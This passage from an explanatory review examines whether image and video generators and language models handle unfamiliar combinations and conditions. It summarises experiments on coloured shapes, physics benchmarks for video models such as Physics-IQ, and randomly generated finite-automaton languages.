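Some new combinations may be accidents. Generators trained only on images of six dots drew from four to nine dots, and a generator this imprecise can produce a new combination without having recombined anything. Imprecision is a less plausible explanation for the digits, which have no values in between. When a generator isn't asked for a particular combination, it is also unclear whether producing a new one counts as a success. Zhao and colleagues point out that some objects come only in certain colours, and a good model would leave the other colours out.

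### Why success comes late

Labels reduce the number of combinations a generator needs in its training data. Okawa and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 5,000 images from the four combinations in the table above, and it learned to draw all four missing ones. The labels probably made this much easier, since they already separate shape, colour and size.

The missing combinations appeared in order of their distance from the training combinations. By the fourth pass through the training data, the model drew roughly the right shapes and sizes, but most of its objects were red, like three of the four training combinations. At around the 20th pass, it began to draw the blue combinations that differed from a training combination by one attribute. The small blue triangle, the only combination that differed by two, appeared suddenly at around the 40th pass.

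The explanation that Okawa and colleagues propose is that success on a combination is the product of success on its parts. The following numbers are invented, but they show what this does to the score for a small blue triangle:

| Stage of training | Shape | Size | Colour | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| Middle | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
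| Late | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

By the middle of training, the average accuracy across the attributes is about two thirds. The product of the accuracies stays near zero until the model gets the last attribute right, because a small red triangle is the wrong picture even if only one of its attributes differs from the prompt.

They also give a formula for how the delay grows with the number of parts. Suppose a task needs $n$ abilities, and the model has a probability $p$ of learning each one at every step and never forgets it. The probability of having all of them after $t$ steps is

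$$P_n(t) = \left(1 - (1-p)^t\right)^n$$

With $p = 0.1$, this gives:

| Steps | One ability | Three abilities | Six abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| 40 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The probability that a model has learned every ability it needs passes one half after 7 steps for one ability, 15 for three and 22 for six. The number of steps grows only logarithmically with the number of abilities, so a model that keeps training should eventually manage combinations of many attributes.

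The formula accounts for a slow start better than for a sudden rise. With three abilities, the probability never increases by more than about 5 percentage points in a step, whereas with one ability it increases by 10 points in the first step. In the experiment, the sharp rise came from colour, which the model got right last. Once shape and size are nearly perfect, the product of the three scores is almost equal to the colour score, so it rises about as fast.

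The small blue triangle appeared 20 passes after the other blue objects, so the model seems to have learned to apply blue to nearby combinations first. This also conflicts with the formula, which assumes that "draw it in blue" is one ability that works everywhere once learned, and so implies that all the blue objects should appear at about the same time.

The choice of training combinations can also prevent a model from drawing unseen ones. In another experiment, the only small objects in training were blue triangles. When Okawa and colleagues asked for small circles, the model drew small triangles. The training images were consistent with "small" meaning "small triangle", since size never changed on its own. Further training on some of the missing combinations either left the error in place or made the model forget combinations it could already draw.

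### Eight kinds of circle and a hundred pairs

Two recent results seem to conflict. In *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, a diffusion model trained on four of eight kinds of circle generated all four kinds missing from its training data. Jeong and colleagues found that performance on missing combinations falls steadily as more are held out.

Jeong and colleagues used rendered scenes and three tasks, each combining two attributes with ten values:

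- Attribution combines the colour of a sphere with the colour of a cube.
- Counting combines a number of spheres, from one to ten, with the colour they share.
- Spatial relations combine a sphere's colour with its direction from a brown sphere, in ten bands of 18 degrees.

Each task has 100 possible pairs. The researchers held out 10, 30, 50 or 80 of them but kept every individual value in the training set. Accuracy on the missing pairs fell in all three tasks as the number held out grew. More training images helped but did not stop the decline. Attribution held up best, followed by counting and then spatial relations.

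The spatial result is the clearest failure to recombine, because accuracy on trained pairs stayed high throughout, whereas in counting it was lower and more variable even on trained pairs. With half the pairs missing from training, the models confused similar colours and miscounted by one, but their errors in direction were scattered over many angles.

The table compares the main features of these studies:

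| | Attributes | Combinations in training | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okawa and colleagues | Shape, colour and size, two values each | 4 of 8 | 5,000 |
| *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization* | Background, colour and size, two values each | 4 of 8 | 200,000 |
| Jeong and colleagues | Two attributes of a scene, ten values each | 20 to 90 of 100 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The share of combinations seen can't explain the conflict. The circle model succeeded with half of them missing, but the scene models made many mistakes at the same coverage.

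The number of images per combination is a better candidate. With 50 pairs in training, 100,000 images leave 2,000 for each pair, compared with 50,000 for each kind of circle. But simple shapes don't need 50,000 images per combination. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, a diffusion Transformer (DiT), the same type of model that Jeong and colleagues used, was trained on 1,500 images per combination and drew one-step and two-step combinations correctly at least 96.9% of the time.

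Jeong and colleagues suggest that earlier studies succeeded because hue and size vary continuously, which covers the space of combinations densely. This explanation is only partly convincing because, although hue and size did vary a little within each class, the training images still formed four separate clusters, with no images where the missing combinations would be.

The most likely explanation is the kind of attribute. A model can get a circle right by making three choices, each between two clearly different values, whereas a spatial relation requires it to place one object at a particular angle to another, wherever the other object is. The number of values is probably not the main obstacle, because the DiT also scored 100% on single objects with ten colours, three shapes and eight sizes. However, that test was easier in one respect, because the model had already seen 190 of the 240 combinations.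 The circle result is also based on sample pictures, without an accuracy figure, so some errors may have gone unreported.

The order in which Jeong and colleagues removed pairs complicates the interpretation of their results. They first removed the ten pairs in which the sphere and the cube have the same colour. The two colours therefore differ in every remaining image, and the missing pairs break this rule. In a further test with everyday objects, they first removed pairs of the same object, such as two laptops. When asked for these pairs, the models often drew one object instead of two. This could be a failure to recombine, but a model that had learned "never two of a kind" would also struggle.

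### Whether simplicity explains the circles

*Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* argues that the circle model succeeded because the correct rule is the simplest one that fits the training data. To study this, the researchers replaced images with points, making each of the eight combinations a corner of a cube. They trained a small network to return whatever point it received, using points near four of the corners. The network also returned points near the other four correctly.

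They then trained other networks to be right at the first four corners and wrong at the rest, for instance by swapping corners. These networks needed larger weights, so they were more complex by the paper's measure. The paper also proves that an estimator that penalises complexity finds the true rule if that rule is the simplest one consistent with the training data.

That condition is harder to establish for an image generator than for the cube. "Return the input" is obviously simpler than a rule that swaps some of the cube's corners, but it is much less obvious that "any colour can appear at any angle" is simpler for an image generator than the alternatives. The experiment also shows only that wrong rules need larger weights in a small network, which does not establish that a preference for small weights made the diffusion model succeed.

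### Continuous and discrete outputs

The type of generator can matter as much as the training set. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* compares four designs that differ in only a few respects:

- MaskGIT turns a picture into a grid of codes from a fixed list, hides some of them and learns to predict the hidden ones.
- GIVT also fills in hidden parts, but predicts continuous numbers instead of codes.
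- MAR fills in hidden parts with continuous numbers as well, using diffusion to produce them.
- DiT hides nothing and removes noise from the whole picture.

MaskGIT did far worse on missing combinations than MAR, GIVT and the DiT. MAR succeeded although it also hides parts of the picture, so hiding them is not the cause. GIVT did much better than MaskGIT without diffusion, so diffusion is not essential. The DiT succeeded even with a compression network trained to produce discrete codes. The researchers therefore attribute the difference mainly to continuous training objectives.

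They then tested the same idea on generators that produce a picture piece by piece in a fixed order. The table gives the percentage of pictures with all three attributes correct:

| Generator | Form of the label | Trained combinations | One-step | Two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | Exact values | 97.3 | 99.0 | 96.9 |
| DiT | Text | 74.2 | 71.4 | 48.4 |
| DiT | Text with some attributes omitted | 76.6 | 62.5 | 1.6 |
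| MaskGIT | Exact values | 85.6 | 52.4 | 0.7 |
| Piece by piece, discrete | Exact values | 86.7 | 38.5 | 6.2 |
| Piece by piece, continuous | Exact values | 90.2 | 64.1 | 46.9 |

MaskGIT's 0.7% is far below the 12.5% expected from random choices and close to the copying baseline. The same paper reports cases in which MaskGIT fell back on the nearest training examples. Changing the learning rate, depth, batch size or training length did not help.

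A continuous objective alone is not enough for a model to generate unseen combinations. When some training descriptions left out an attribute, the DiT's two-step score fell to 1.6%, almost as low as MaskGIT's. It might then draw a large red triangle when asked for a large blue one. When labels are missing, the model must infer from the images what varies, and four combinations provide little evidence of this. This supports the idea that labels accounted for much of the generalisation in Okawa and colleagues' experiment.

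The comparison also changes the input and the prediction target together. MaskGIT reads and predicts discrete codes, while the other three designs read and predict continuous numbers, so the input could contribute to the difference. The researchers treat the two as a single design choice and say they can only speculate about the mechanism. One plausible reason is that MaskGIT's training loss gives no credit for a code that is nearly right. Adding a second, continuous training task, predicting its own internal representation of hidden parts, improved its results considerably but did not close the gap.

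The advantage is less certain on photographs of faces. On the nearest-photograph measure from the first section, the DiT succeeded 27% of the time, MaskGIT 21%, and MaskGIT with the extra task 31%. With 100 pictures per model, these differences could be due to chance. When the measure used the five nearest photographs, the DiT had a clearer lead over the ordinary MaskGIT, 36% to 16%.

### Adding up separately learned attributes

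A generator can also combine attributes without ever receiving a joint label. Suppose it has learned three distributions of pictures: ordinary rooms, $P_0$, rooms with a couch, $P_1$, and rooms with a painting, $P_2$. If the couch and the painting don't affect each other, rooms with both follow

$$P(x) \propto \frac{P_1(x)\,P_2(x)}{P_0(x)}$$

where dividing by $P_0$ avoids counting the room itself twice. A diffusion model represents a distribution by its score, the direction in which a small change makes a picture more probable most quickly. Products of probabilities turn into sums of scores, so one can simply use $s_1 + s_2 - s_0$.

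In *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026) distinguish two reasons why this can fail. The first is inference-time approximation error, which arises because the sum is exact for finished images but generally not for the noisy ones a diffusion model produces during generation. The second is score estimation error, meaning that the learned scores are unreliable in regions with few training examples.

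They measured both with clouds of points in two dimensions, where they could calculate the exact scores. In one case, $P_0$ has a variance of 1 in both directions, $P_1$ has a variance of 10 horizontally and 1 vertically, and $P_2$ the reverse. For such clouds, the inverse variances add and subtract like the scores. The combined horizontal variance is therefore

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{10} + 1 - 1\right)^{-1} = 10$$

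and the vertical variance is also 10. A typical point of the combined cloud is far out in both directions, whereas a typical training point is far out in one at most.

The next table gives the distance between the generated points and the correct cloud, so lower is better. The correction is Feynman–Kac correction, a recent method that follows many candidates at once (256 here) and keeps those that best match the target. "Separable" means the two conditions affect different directions independently.

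| Target cloud | Learned scores | Learned scores, corrected | Exact scores | Exact scores, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution, separable | 0.075 | 0.078 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| In-distribution, not separable | 0.096 | 0.079 | 0.066 | 0.033 |
| OOD, separable | 0.395 | 2.821 | 0.112 | 0.114 |
| OOD, not separable | 0.852 | 2.832 | 0.638 | 0.082 |

The correction works even for an OOD target when the scores are exact, reducing the distance from 0.638 to 0.082. But it makes the OOD results much worse when the scores are learned, because errors in the scores lead it to keep the wrong candidates. The main problem in these OOD tests was therefore what the model had learned, which a better way of combining the scores could not fix.

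Pictures of rooms showed a similar pattern. When the training images included many rooms with both objects, the corrected method produced a couch with a painting and also a couch with a coffee table. When such rooms made up less than 2% of each training set, it produced a couch with a painting only some of the time. It never produced a couch with a coffee table, which need the same floor space, and many pictures were badly warped. Soiffer and colleagues show sample pictures but don't report success rates.

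They conjecture that no efficient method applied after training can solve such cases with ordinary diffusion models, but their experiments test only one family of corrections. The conjecture doesn't contradict the success with circles, because there the model received the complete label and could apply whatever it had learned about labels in general, which adding up scores doesn't allow. In line with this, Soiffer and colleagues found larger score errors when they combined separate models, each trained on one condition, than when one model had learned all the conditions.

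### Failing to encode and failing to draw

A generated picture may be wrong because the model represents the requested combination incorrectly, or because it represents the combination correctly but can't draw it. Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, investigated this with autoencoders, in which one network (the encoder) reduces a picture to a few numbers and another (the decoder) draws a picture from them. The input is a picture of the unseen combination rather than a label.

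In one dataset, squares never appeared on the right-hand side during training, although other shapes did. Given a square on the right, the models typically drew another shape, such as an ellipse, in the correct place. The error was already present in the encoder's output, which was shifted towards the outputs for familiar combinations.

To test whether the decoder was responsible, Montero and colleagues removed it and trained encoders to output the true attributes directly. These encoders made the same kind of error. They also trained a complete model on all combinations, froze its decoder and retrained only the encoder with some combinations missing. The failures remained, although the decoder had learned to draw every combination. Encoding errors were therefore enough to cause the failures. The experiments don't show whether a decoder that had never drawn a square on the right could do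 so from the correct numbers.

The same models succeeded when the attributes controlled different parts of the picture. For example, they could produce unfamiliar pairings of floor and wall colours, or of shape and background colour. Montero and colleagues call such attributes non-interactive, because each pixel depends on only one of them. Shape and position interact, because together they determine which pixels belong to the object. The floor-and-wall test also left about half as many combinations out of training as the comparable test of shape and colour, so greater coverage may have helped.

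This distinction fits the results on scenes and rooms. The colours of a sphere and a cube affect separate pixels, and they were the easiest pair for Jeong and colleagues' models to combine. A couch and a painting were easier to combine than a couch and a coffee table. But models can sometimes combine attributes that interact. Shape, colour and size all affect the same pixels of a single object, and the DiT combined them almost perfectly.

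A generator that receives labels doesn't have to recognise anything in a picture, so its failures must arise in reading the label or in drawing the image. Jeong and colleagues tested the first possibility by giving their generators a separately trained label encoder that kept the attributes clearly apart. The encoder barely improved accuracy on missing pairs in one type of diffusion model. It helped the DiT more, but accuracy still fell as they held out more pairs. Most of the difficulty in these scenes therefore seems to be in drawing the combination.

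## Video continued from unfamiliar starting conditions

A tester can prompt a video generator with the first frames of a video, which show what objects are present, how large they are and how fast they move. The model generates the rest, and the tester compares the motion with what physics requires. Two frames are enough to set a speed, since a ball that moves 0.3 units in a tenth of a second is travelling at 3 units per second. In a simple scene, the laws of motion then allow only one correct continuation, whereas a request for a small blue triangle has many valid answers.

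### Balls in a simulated world

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video generators on clips from Box2D, a two-dimensional mechanics simulator. Each clip shows a ball moving sideways at constant speed, two balls colliding head-on and bouncing apart without losing energy, or a ball thrown sideways and falling under gravity. The clips have 32 frames and last 3.2 seconds, and the generator receives the first three frames.

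The training videos use radii from 0.7 to 1.5 and speeds from 1 to 4. In-distribution tests use new values inside these ranges. Out-of-distribution tests use radii of 0.3–0.6 or 1.5–2.0, speeds of 0–0.8 or 4.5–6.0, or both.

The generators are diffusion Transformers with 22 million to 310 million parameters, trained from scratch on 30,000 to 3 million videos. Only the autoencoder that compresses the frames was pretrained on real images and video. It is unlikely to cause errors, because compressing and restoring a correct video barely changed the measured speeds.

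To score a film, a program finds the centre of each ball from its coloured pixels and calculates its velocity from one frame to the next. The error is the average difference from the simulator:

$$e = \frac{1}{N|T|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t \in T}\left|v_t^i - \hat{v}_t^i\right|$$

Here $N$ is the number of balls, $T$ is the set of frames in which they are fully in view, $v_t^i$ is the measured velocity of ball $i$ in frame $t$, and $\hat{v}_t^i$ is its true velocity. Even a correct video of uniform motion scores about 0.010, because the measurement is slightly imprecise.

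On familiar values, the smallest network had an error of 0.022 after training on 30,000 films of uniform motion. The 310-million-parameter network, trained on 3 million films, reached 0.012, almost the best possible score. On out-of-distribution values, its error was 0.427, about 35 times as high. More data and larger networks did not solve this problem for any of the three kinds of motion. The result for data is not very surprising, since 3 million films with speeds between 1 and 4 contain no more examples of a speed of 5 than 30,000 do.

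A method that replaced every unfamiliar speed with the nearest trained one would have an average error of 0.6 for the slow balls and 1.25 for the fast ones, if the test speeds were spread evenly. The network's average error of 0.427 is lower than either, but it also covers tests in which only the radius was unfamiliar, which were presumably easier. The average alone therefore doesn't show whether the network did better than this simple method.

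### Gaps inside the trained range

In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues trained a network only on balls moving at speeds of 1.0–1.25 and 3.75–4.0, then tested it on speeds in between. In the network's continuations, the balls sped up or slowed down after the first frames, towards one of the two trained ranges. When the gap between the ranges was narrower, the network continued most of the films correctly. It also improved when the researchers put some of the missing speeds back into the training set while keeping the total number of films the same.

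Collisions gave a similar result. The researchers left certain pairs of starting speeds for the two balls out of the training data. Errors were small when training examples surrounded the missing pairs and large when the missing pairs lay outside the trained region.

All of these missing speeds are outside the training distribution, but their position relative to the training data matters a lot. The required rule, keeping the speed the same, is very simple. The small network in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* learned to return unfamiliar points unchanged, but that result does not carry over to every generator with an equally simple task.

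### New combinations of familiar objects

The third setting has eight kinds of object, four of which fall and collide in each film. There are 70 ways to choose four kinds from eight. Kang and colleagues used up to 60 of these sets for training and kept ten for testing. The objects start at rest, so one frame is enough as the fixed part. Automatic tracking was unreliable in such crowded scenes, so ten people judged from their first impression whether each film obeyed physics. The table gives the percentage of films they judged abnormal:

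| Network | Sets in training | Familiar sets | New sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million parameters | 6 | 3 | 67 |
| 456 million parameters | 30 | 3 | 18 |
| 456 million parameters | 60 | 2 | 10 |
| 90 million parameters | 60 | 3 | 24 |

The paper concludes that developers should increase the variety of combinations rather than just the amount of data. The experiment doesn't fully separate the two, because the training data grew from 600,000 videos to 6 million as the number of sets rose from 6 to 60.

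The new sets are also less novel than they look. Any two kinds of object appear together in 15 of the 70 sets, and only ten sets were held out, so every pair appeared together in at least five of the training sets. If most collisions involve two objects at a time, the training data included nearly every type of collision in the new sets. A quick human judgement is probably more lenient than a measurement of speed, so the 10% is hard to compare with the errors on single balls.

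### When colour, size, speed and shape disagree

To find out how the generators use their training films, Kang and colleagues trained them on films in which two attributes always went together, and then tested the opposite pairings:

| Training films | First frames of the test | Continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Red balls, blue squares | Blue ball | Turns into a blue square |
| Slow balls, fast squares | Fast ball | Turns into a fast square |
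| Small red balls, large blue balls | Small blue ball | Stays blue but grows |
| Slow red balls, fast blue balls | Slow blue ball | Stays blue but speeds up |

Colour took priority over shape in all 1,400 tests and over size in all 202. Across all the pairs of attributes, the order of priority was colour, size, speed, shape. Replacing the autoencoder with one from another video model did not change this order.

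The training films are equally consistent with "things stay as they are" and "blue things are square", because every object keeps its shape and colour never varies separately from shape. Okawa and colleagues' image generator made a similar mistake when the only small objects in its training set were triangles. The video result is more striking because the first frames show the blue ball and the network only has to keep it.

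Kang and colleagues describe this behaviour as "case-based", meaning the generator imitates the most similar training film. They suggest that similarity depends on how many pixels would have to change. Recolouring a ball changes its whole surface, while turning it into a square changes little more than the corners. They tested this idea with blue balls and red rings. Turning a ring into a ball requires filling the hole, which changes many more pixels, and the generator no longer always preserved colour. A red ring became either a red ball or a blue ring.

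The order therefore depends on both the attributes and how far apart their values are. When speed and size varied continuously, the network usually preserved both and favoured size only slightly, at the extremes.

Another experiment tested whether misleading examples could change the direction of motion. The researchers trained one network on films of balls moving right at speeds of 2.5 to 4.0, and another on the same films plus their mirror images. When shown a slower ball moving right, the first network always kept it moving right, but usually too fast. The second sometimes reversed its direction. Kang and colleagues suggest that the mirrored films were the closest match, but the original films were closer in velocity. For example, a ball moving right at 1.0 differs by 1.5 from one moving right at 2.5 and by 3.5 from one moving left at 2.5. Either similarity depends on more than velocity,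 or the matching is imprecise.

In one training set, either a blue square moved while a red ball stood still, or the ball bounced off a wall while the square stood still. The network correctly continued a film in which both moved, though no training film showed this, so it was not simply replaying a whole film. But when no training film of a bounce included a red ball, the ball sometimes vanished after a collision. These results suggest that the networks matched and recombined parts of films.

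However, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, examined three larger, publicly available video generators. They gave each model simulated films with added noise and used a simple linear formula to predict physical quantities from its internal activity. They could predict speed, momentum and the strength of gravity, often far more accurately than from the noisy input. For gravity, the advantage remained when the input was almost free of noise. Changing the activity along a direction identified by the formula could make a ball roll the opposite way.

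So these models compute some physical quantities, and at least one of these quantities affects the output. The formulas also worked partly on shapes and backgrounds that were new to them, but these may not have been new to the video models. A model can represent a quantity accurately and still produce the wrong motion, much as the Manhattan network had an accurate map but failed to keep track of its position on it.

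### Continuing films of real experiments

Physics tests for deployed video models usually compare the output with new recordings. Physics-IQ, a benchmark by Motamed and colleagues, has 66 experiments with solids, fluids, heat, light and magnets, each filmed twice from three angles. The model receives a text description and either the first three seconds of an eight-second recording or a single frame from the end of that opening, then generates the remaining five seconds.

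Three of the four measures compare where movement occurs in the generated and real films. They divide the area where both films show movement by the area where at least one does, giving 1 for a perfect match. One version ignores time, another compares frame by frame, and the third accounts for the amount of movement at each point. The fourth measure is the average squared difference between pixels. Two takes of the same experiment never match exactly, so the score of a second real take against the first serves as the upper limit.

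*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) found three problems with the benchmark. The text for 69 of the 198 test films was unclear or wrong. Irrelevant movement appeared in 59 of the real recordings, such as the movement of tools that released a falling object. The original score also averages each measure over all experiments before dividing by the ceiling, so a model could score above the ceiling on very repeatable experiments but never reach full marks on less repeatable ones.

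They rewrote the text, froze the irrelevant parts of the recordings and calculated a score for each film separately:

$$s = \frac{1}{4}\left[\min\left(1, \frac{r_{\text{MSE}}}{v_{\text{MSE}}}\right) + \sum_{k=1}^{3}\min\left(1, \frac{v_k}{r_k}\right)\right]$$

$v_k$ is the overlap between the generated film and the first take, and $r_k$ is the overlap between the two takes. $v_{\text{MSE}}$ and $r_{\text{MSE}}$ are the corresponding pixel differences, and their fraction is reversed because a lower difference is better. If the generated film has an overlap of 0.3 with the first take and the second take has an overlap of 0.6, that measure contributes 0.5 to the sum.

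The corrections changed the ranking of the six models tested (scores out of 100):

| Model | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |

The best score on the original benchmark at the time was 62.6, from a different system, so even that was well below the ceiling.

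Better text prompts alone doubled Sora 2's original score, from 12.7 to 25.3, mainly because the model moved the camera less. Much of the original score therefore reflected camera movement rather than physics. With the original prompts, Sora 2 had also scored 42.8 in October 2025 but 13.5 that December, so a deployed model's score may apply to a version that no longer exists.

The text can also give away the answer. In one original description, a tennis ball rolls out of a pipe towards a rubber duck. The corrected text says that the ball hits the duck, which indicates its speed but also reveals the collision. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises the same concern about a falling apple, which the model may show falling only because the text says it does.

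Comparing a generated video with a recording can also penalise a valid alternative, as Rädsch and colleagues acknowledge. If a tower of blocks could fall to either side, a video in which it falls the opposite way from the recording may be physically correct and still score badly.

### Films that look right and are wrong

Testing a law directly avoids the need for a reference film. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, designed 40 such tests, many of which use ratios because the true scale and speed of a generated film are unknown. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees with speed $u$ reaches a height $H$ and lands at a distance $R$:

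$$H = \frac{u^2}{4g}, \qquad R = \frac{u^2}{g}, \qquad \frac{H}{R} = \frac{1}{4}$$

The launch speed and gravity $g$ cancel, so a program can measure both lengths in pixels.

A language model that can process images first rates, from 0 to 100, whether the objects persist and move continuously. This consistency rating $C$ makes up 15% of the total and the physical measurement $P$ makes up 85%, but $P$ counts only if $C$ is at least 80. Among eight models tested, Seedance 2.5 scored highest, with 57.8 out of 100, followed by MiniMax-H3 with 54.9. The lowest score was 18.8.

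The free-fall films looked consistent but scored poorly on physics. All of them passed the consistency check, yet their average total was only 26.6. A film that passes gets between 12 and 15 points for consistency, so the average physical score must have been between about 14 and 17 out of 100. Correct animations of the 40 experiments averaged 97.5 on the physical measurements, so the formulas are not the main cause of the low scores. However, generated films are harder to track than clean animations, so measurement errors may account for some of the lost points.

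In another example, floating ice melts in a glass of water, which leaves the water level unchanged. If the ice contains a stone, the level drops, because the stone displaces its own weight of water while the ice holds it up, but only its own volume once it sinks. Seedance scored 95.6 on plain ice. On ice with a stone, it scored full marks for consistency and zero for physics. Keeping the water level constant in both scenes could produce these scores, but they don't show whether Seedance did this.

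All eight models scored above 93 on a test of whether water settles at the same level in connected vessels. The natural copying baseline for this test is a video that repeats its first frame, and without its score it is hard to tell how much physics the task requires.

Two human raters agreed on which of two videos was better, or that they were tied, in only 56.6% of cases. Gao and colleagues' physical score agreed with a human rater in 51.6% of cases, and a language model judging the videos directly did so in 43.4%. The physical score is therefore more reliable than the language model, but small differences in score between video models mean little.

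Chain reactions are harder still. In *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) built 50 simulated scenes in which one event sets off the next, such as a row of dominoes. Nine publicly available models received the first frame and a description of each scene. The average overlap with the correct movement was 0.194 when the comparison ignored time and 0.043 when the movement also had to happen at the right time. The models had some success predicting where movement would occur, but very little predicting when.

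Giving the model a fuller description, with the main events in order, helped it show the right events more than it improved the motion. The score for showing the right events rose from 0.193 to 0.325, while the frame-by-frame overlap rose only from 0.043 to 0.067. Stretching and compressing the generated videos to fit the correct timing raised the overlap to 0.104. These scores are low partly because the measure is strict. Small differences in friction can change a long chain reaction, and a single simulation gives no estimate of the highest achievable score, as the second takes in Physics-IQ do.

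Li and colleagues examined 90 films more closely and found that the first error was usually more basic than a wrong trajectory. In 84.4% of these films, the first error was an inconsistency in the scene or a missing event, rather than a mistake in the causes, order or outcome of events.

*Apple-π* (2026) tries to test separately whether a model can read the physical quantities, choose the law and produce the motion. The best video model scored 0.473 out of 1 overall. Another, VBVR-Wan2.2, scored 0.923 for reproducing the numbers in the picture but only 0.001 for choosing the right formula. The formula task offers four options, so even guessing should score much higher than that. The low score probably reflects trouble writing an answer in a video as much as inability to choose the right law.

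### What is new when the training set is unknown

Filming a new experiment guarantees only that the recording is new. The training data may already include the same kind of event, since ordinary video is full of falling objects and spilled water. The recording also stops being new once it is public, and several developers have already used Physics-IQ to improve their systems. A high score therefore cannot establish that a model generalises beyond its training data.

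A low score is also weak evidence about how a model handles unfamiliar conditions. If a model gets free fall wrong after training on many videos of falling objects, it has failed on something that was probably in-distribution. *World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that current video generators capture regularities that correlate with physics but don't enforce physical laws. The tests on filmed scenes support that description, but only controlled experiments show what happens when those regularities no longer hold.

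To test whether pretraining helps, Kang and colleagues further trained Stable Video Diffusion, which was pretrained on internet video, on their simulated films of uniform motion. Its out-of-distribution error was 0.908, compared with 0.358 for a network trained only on the simulated films. So pretraining on real video did not teach the model a usable law of inertia. But the pretrained model also did worse on familiar speeds (an error of 0.051 against 0.014), so it may have adapted badly to plain coloured balls.

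Changing one detail of a scene is more informative when the training data are unknown. Li and colleagues made 225 pairs of scenes by deleting, moving or resizing an object, or changing its mass. A model that reproduced a familiar video would continue both members of a pair in the same way. The models continued some pairs almost identically when they should have differed, and in others they changed movement that should have stayed the same. Success on many such pairs would be good evidence that a model responds to the actual conditions, even if none of the scenes could be proved absent from its training data.

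Testers can also choose a change that ordinary video is unlikely to contain. *Learning 3D-Gaussian Simulators from RGB Videos* (2025) removes the ground from beneath an object. A learned simulator that represents objects explicitly in 3D continued the motion plausibly, although its training scenes always had a floor. A version of the video model Cosmos, fine-tuned for the comparison, often left the object hanging in the air. Cosmos's original training data are too large to rule out similar scenes, but vanishing floors are rare enough in real footage that the starting condition was probably outside the training distribution for both models.

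## Invented languages and altered conventions given to deployed models

To test a deployed model on something new, a tester has to pick a task that the model's training data are unlikely to contain. The tester can draw the task at random from a large set, change a convention that the model handles well, or use a subject on which people have published very little.

### A language drawn at random

Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025), in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, test whether language models can learn a new artificial language from examples in the prompt. Each language is the set of strings that a finite automaton accepts. The automaton reads a string of the letters a, b and c one letter at a time, moving between three states, and accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state. A program randomly chooses where each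 letter leads from each state and which states are accepting. It discards automata in which all states are accepting, none are, or some state is unreachable.

The following table describes one such machine. It starts in state 0, which is also its only accepting state:

| Current state | Next state after a | after b | after c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

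In effect, the machine counts a as 0, b as 1 and c as 2, and accepts a string if the total is a multiple of 3.

In the first task, the prompt contains 30 accepted strings of ten letters and an unfinished string of five letters. For this machine, the examples might include "bbacacbabb", "cabcaabbca" and "accbabacab", and the unfinished string might be "cbcaa". The model has to add one to five letters so that the machine accepts the result. The letters of "cbcaa" add up to 5, so "b" (total 6) and "cc" (total 9) are both valid completions.

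The second task gives the model more information about the machine. After each letter, the prompt shows a 1 if the machine is in an accepting state and a 0 if it isn't, so "cbcaab" becomes "c0b1c0a0a0b1". The model sees 30 letters and the first 29 outputs, then predicts the 30th output.

### Language models against pattern matching

For comparison, the researchers used n-gram programs, which are copying baselines that match only recent characters against the examples in the prompt. The 6-gram program takes the last five characters, finds where they appeared earlier in the prompt, and copies what usually came next. If it finds no match, it tries a shorter sequence. Another program tries every possible three-state machine, keeps those that fit the examples, and gives the answer most of them produce.

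| Method | Completing a string (%) | Predicting the last output (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random letters, or always the same output | 53.3 | 68.9 |
| 4-gram program | 89.6 | 91.1 |
| 6-gram program | 91.7 | 93.5 |
| Search through all machines | 100.0 | 96.4 |
| Best language model, generic prompt | 82.8 | 88.7 |
| GPT-5, generic prompt | 77.9 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5, told about a three-state machine | 66.0 | 96.7 |
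| GPT-5, told about a house with three rooms | 87.5 | 96.6 |

With generic prompts, none of the 25 language models matched the 4-gram program on either task. The best models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet on completion and Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, on prediction. Copying works well here because, in many random machines, some short sequence of letters always leads to the same state. Even a program that ignored the unfinished string and added a common ending from the examples scored 84.7%.

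The machine in the table above has no such sequence, since every letter affects the total equally. Gupta and colleagues read 60 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations for it, and none described the sum. The model mostly used short-range rules, such as "a never changes the output". It was right 93.5% of the time when the last letter and the previous output determined the answer, and 43.8% of the time otherwise, compared with 60.7% for the 6-gram program in those remaining cases.

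Neither trouble reading the letters nor the Transformer architecture explains the low scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, o3-mini and GPT-5 all scored 100% when asked whether similar strings matched a given pattern. Separating the letters with commas, so that every model processed them one at a time, lowered the scores. Gupta and colleagues also cite earlier work in which Transformers trained from scratch on many such languages beat n-gram programs. More examples did help on the second task, where a model from the Mistral family roughly matched the 6-gram program when given 600 letters instead of 30.

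### Telling the model what to look for

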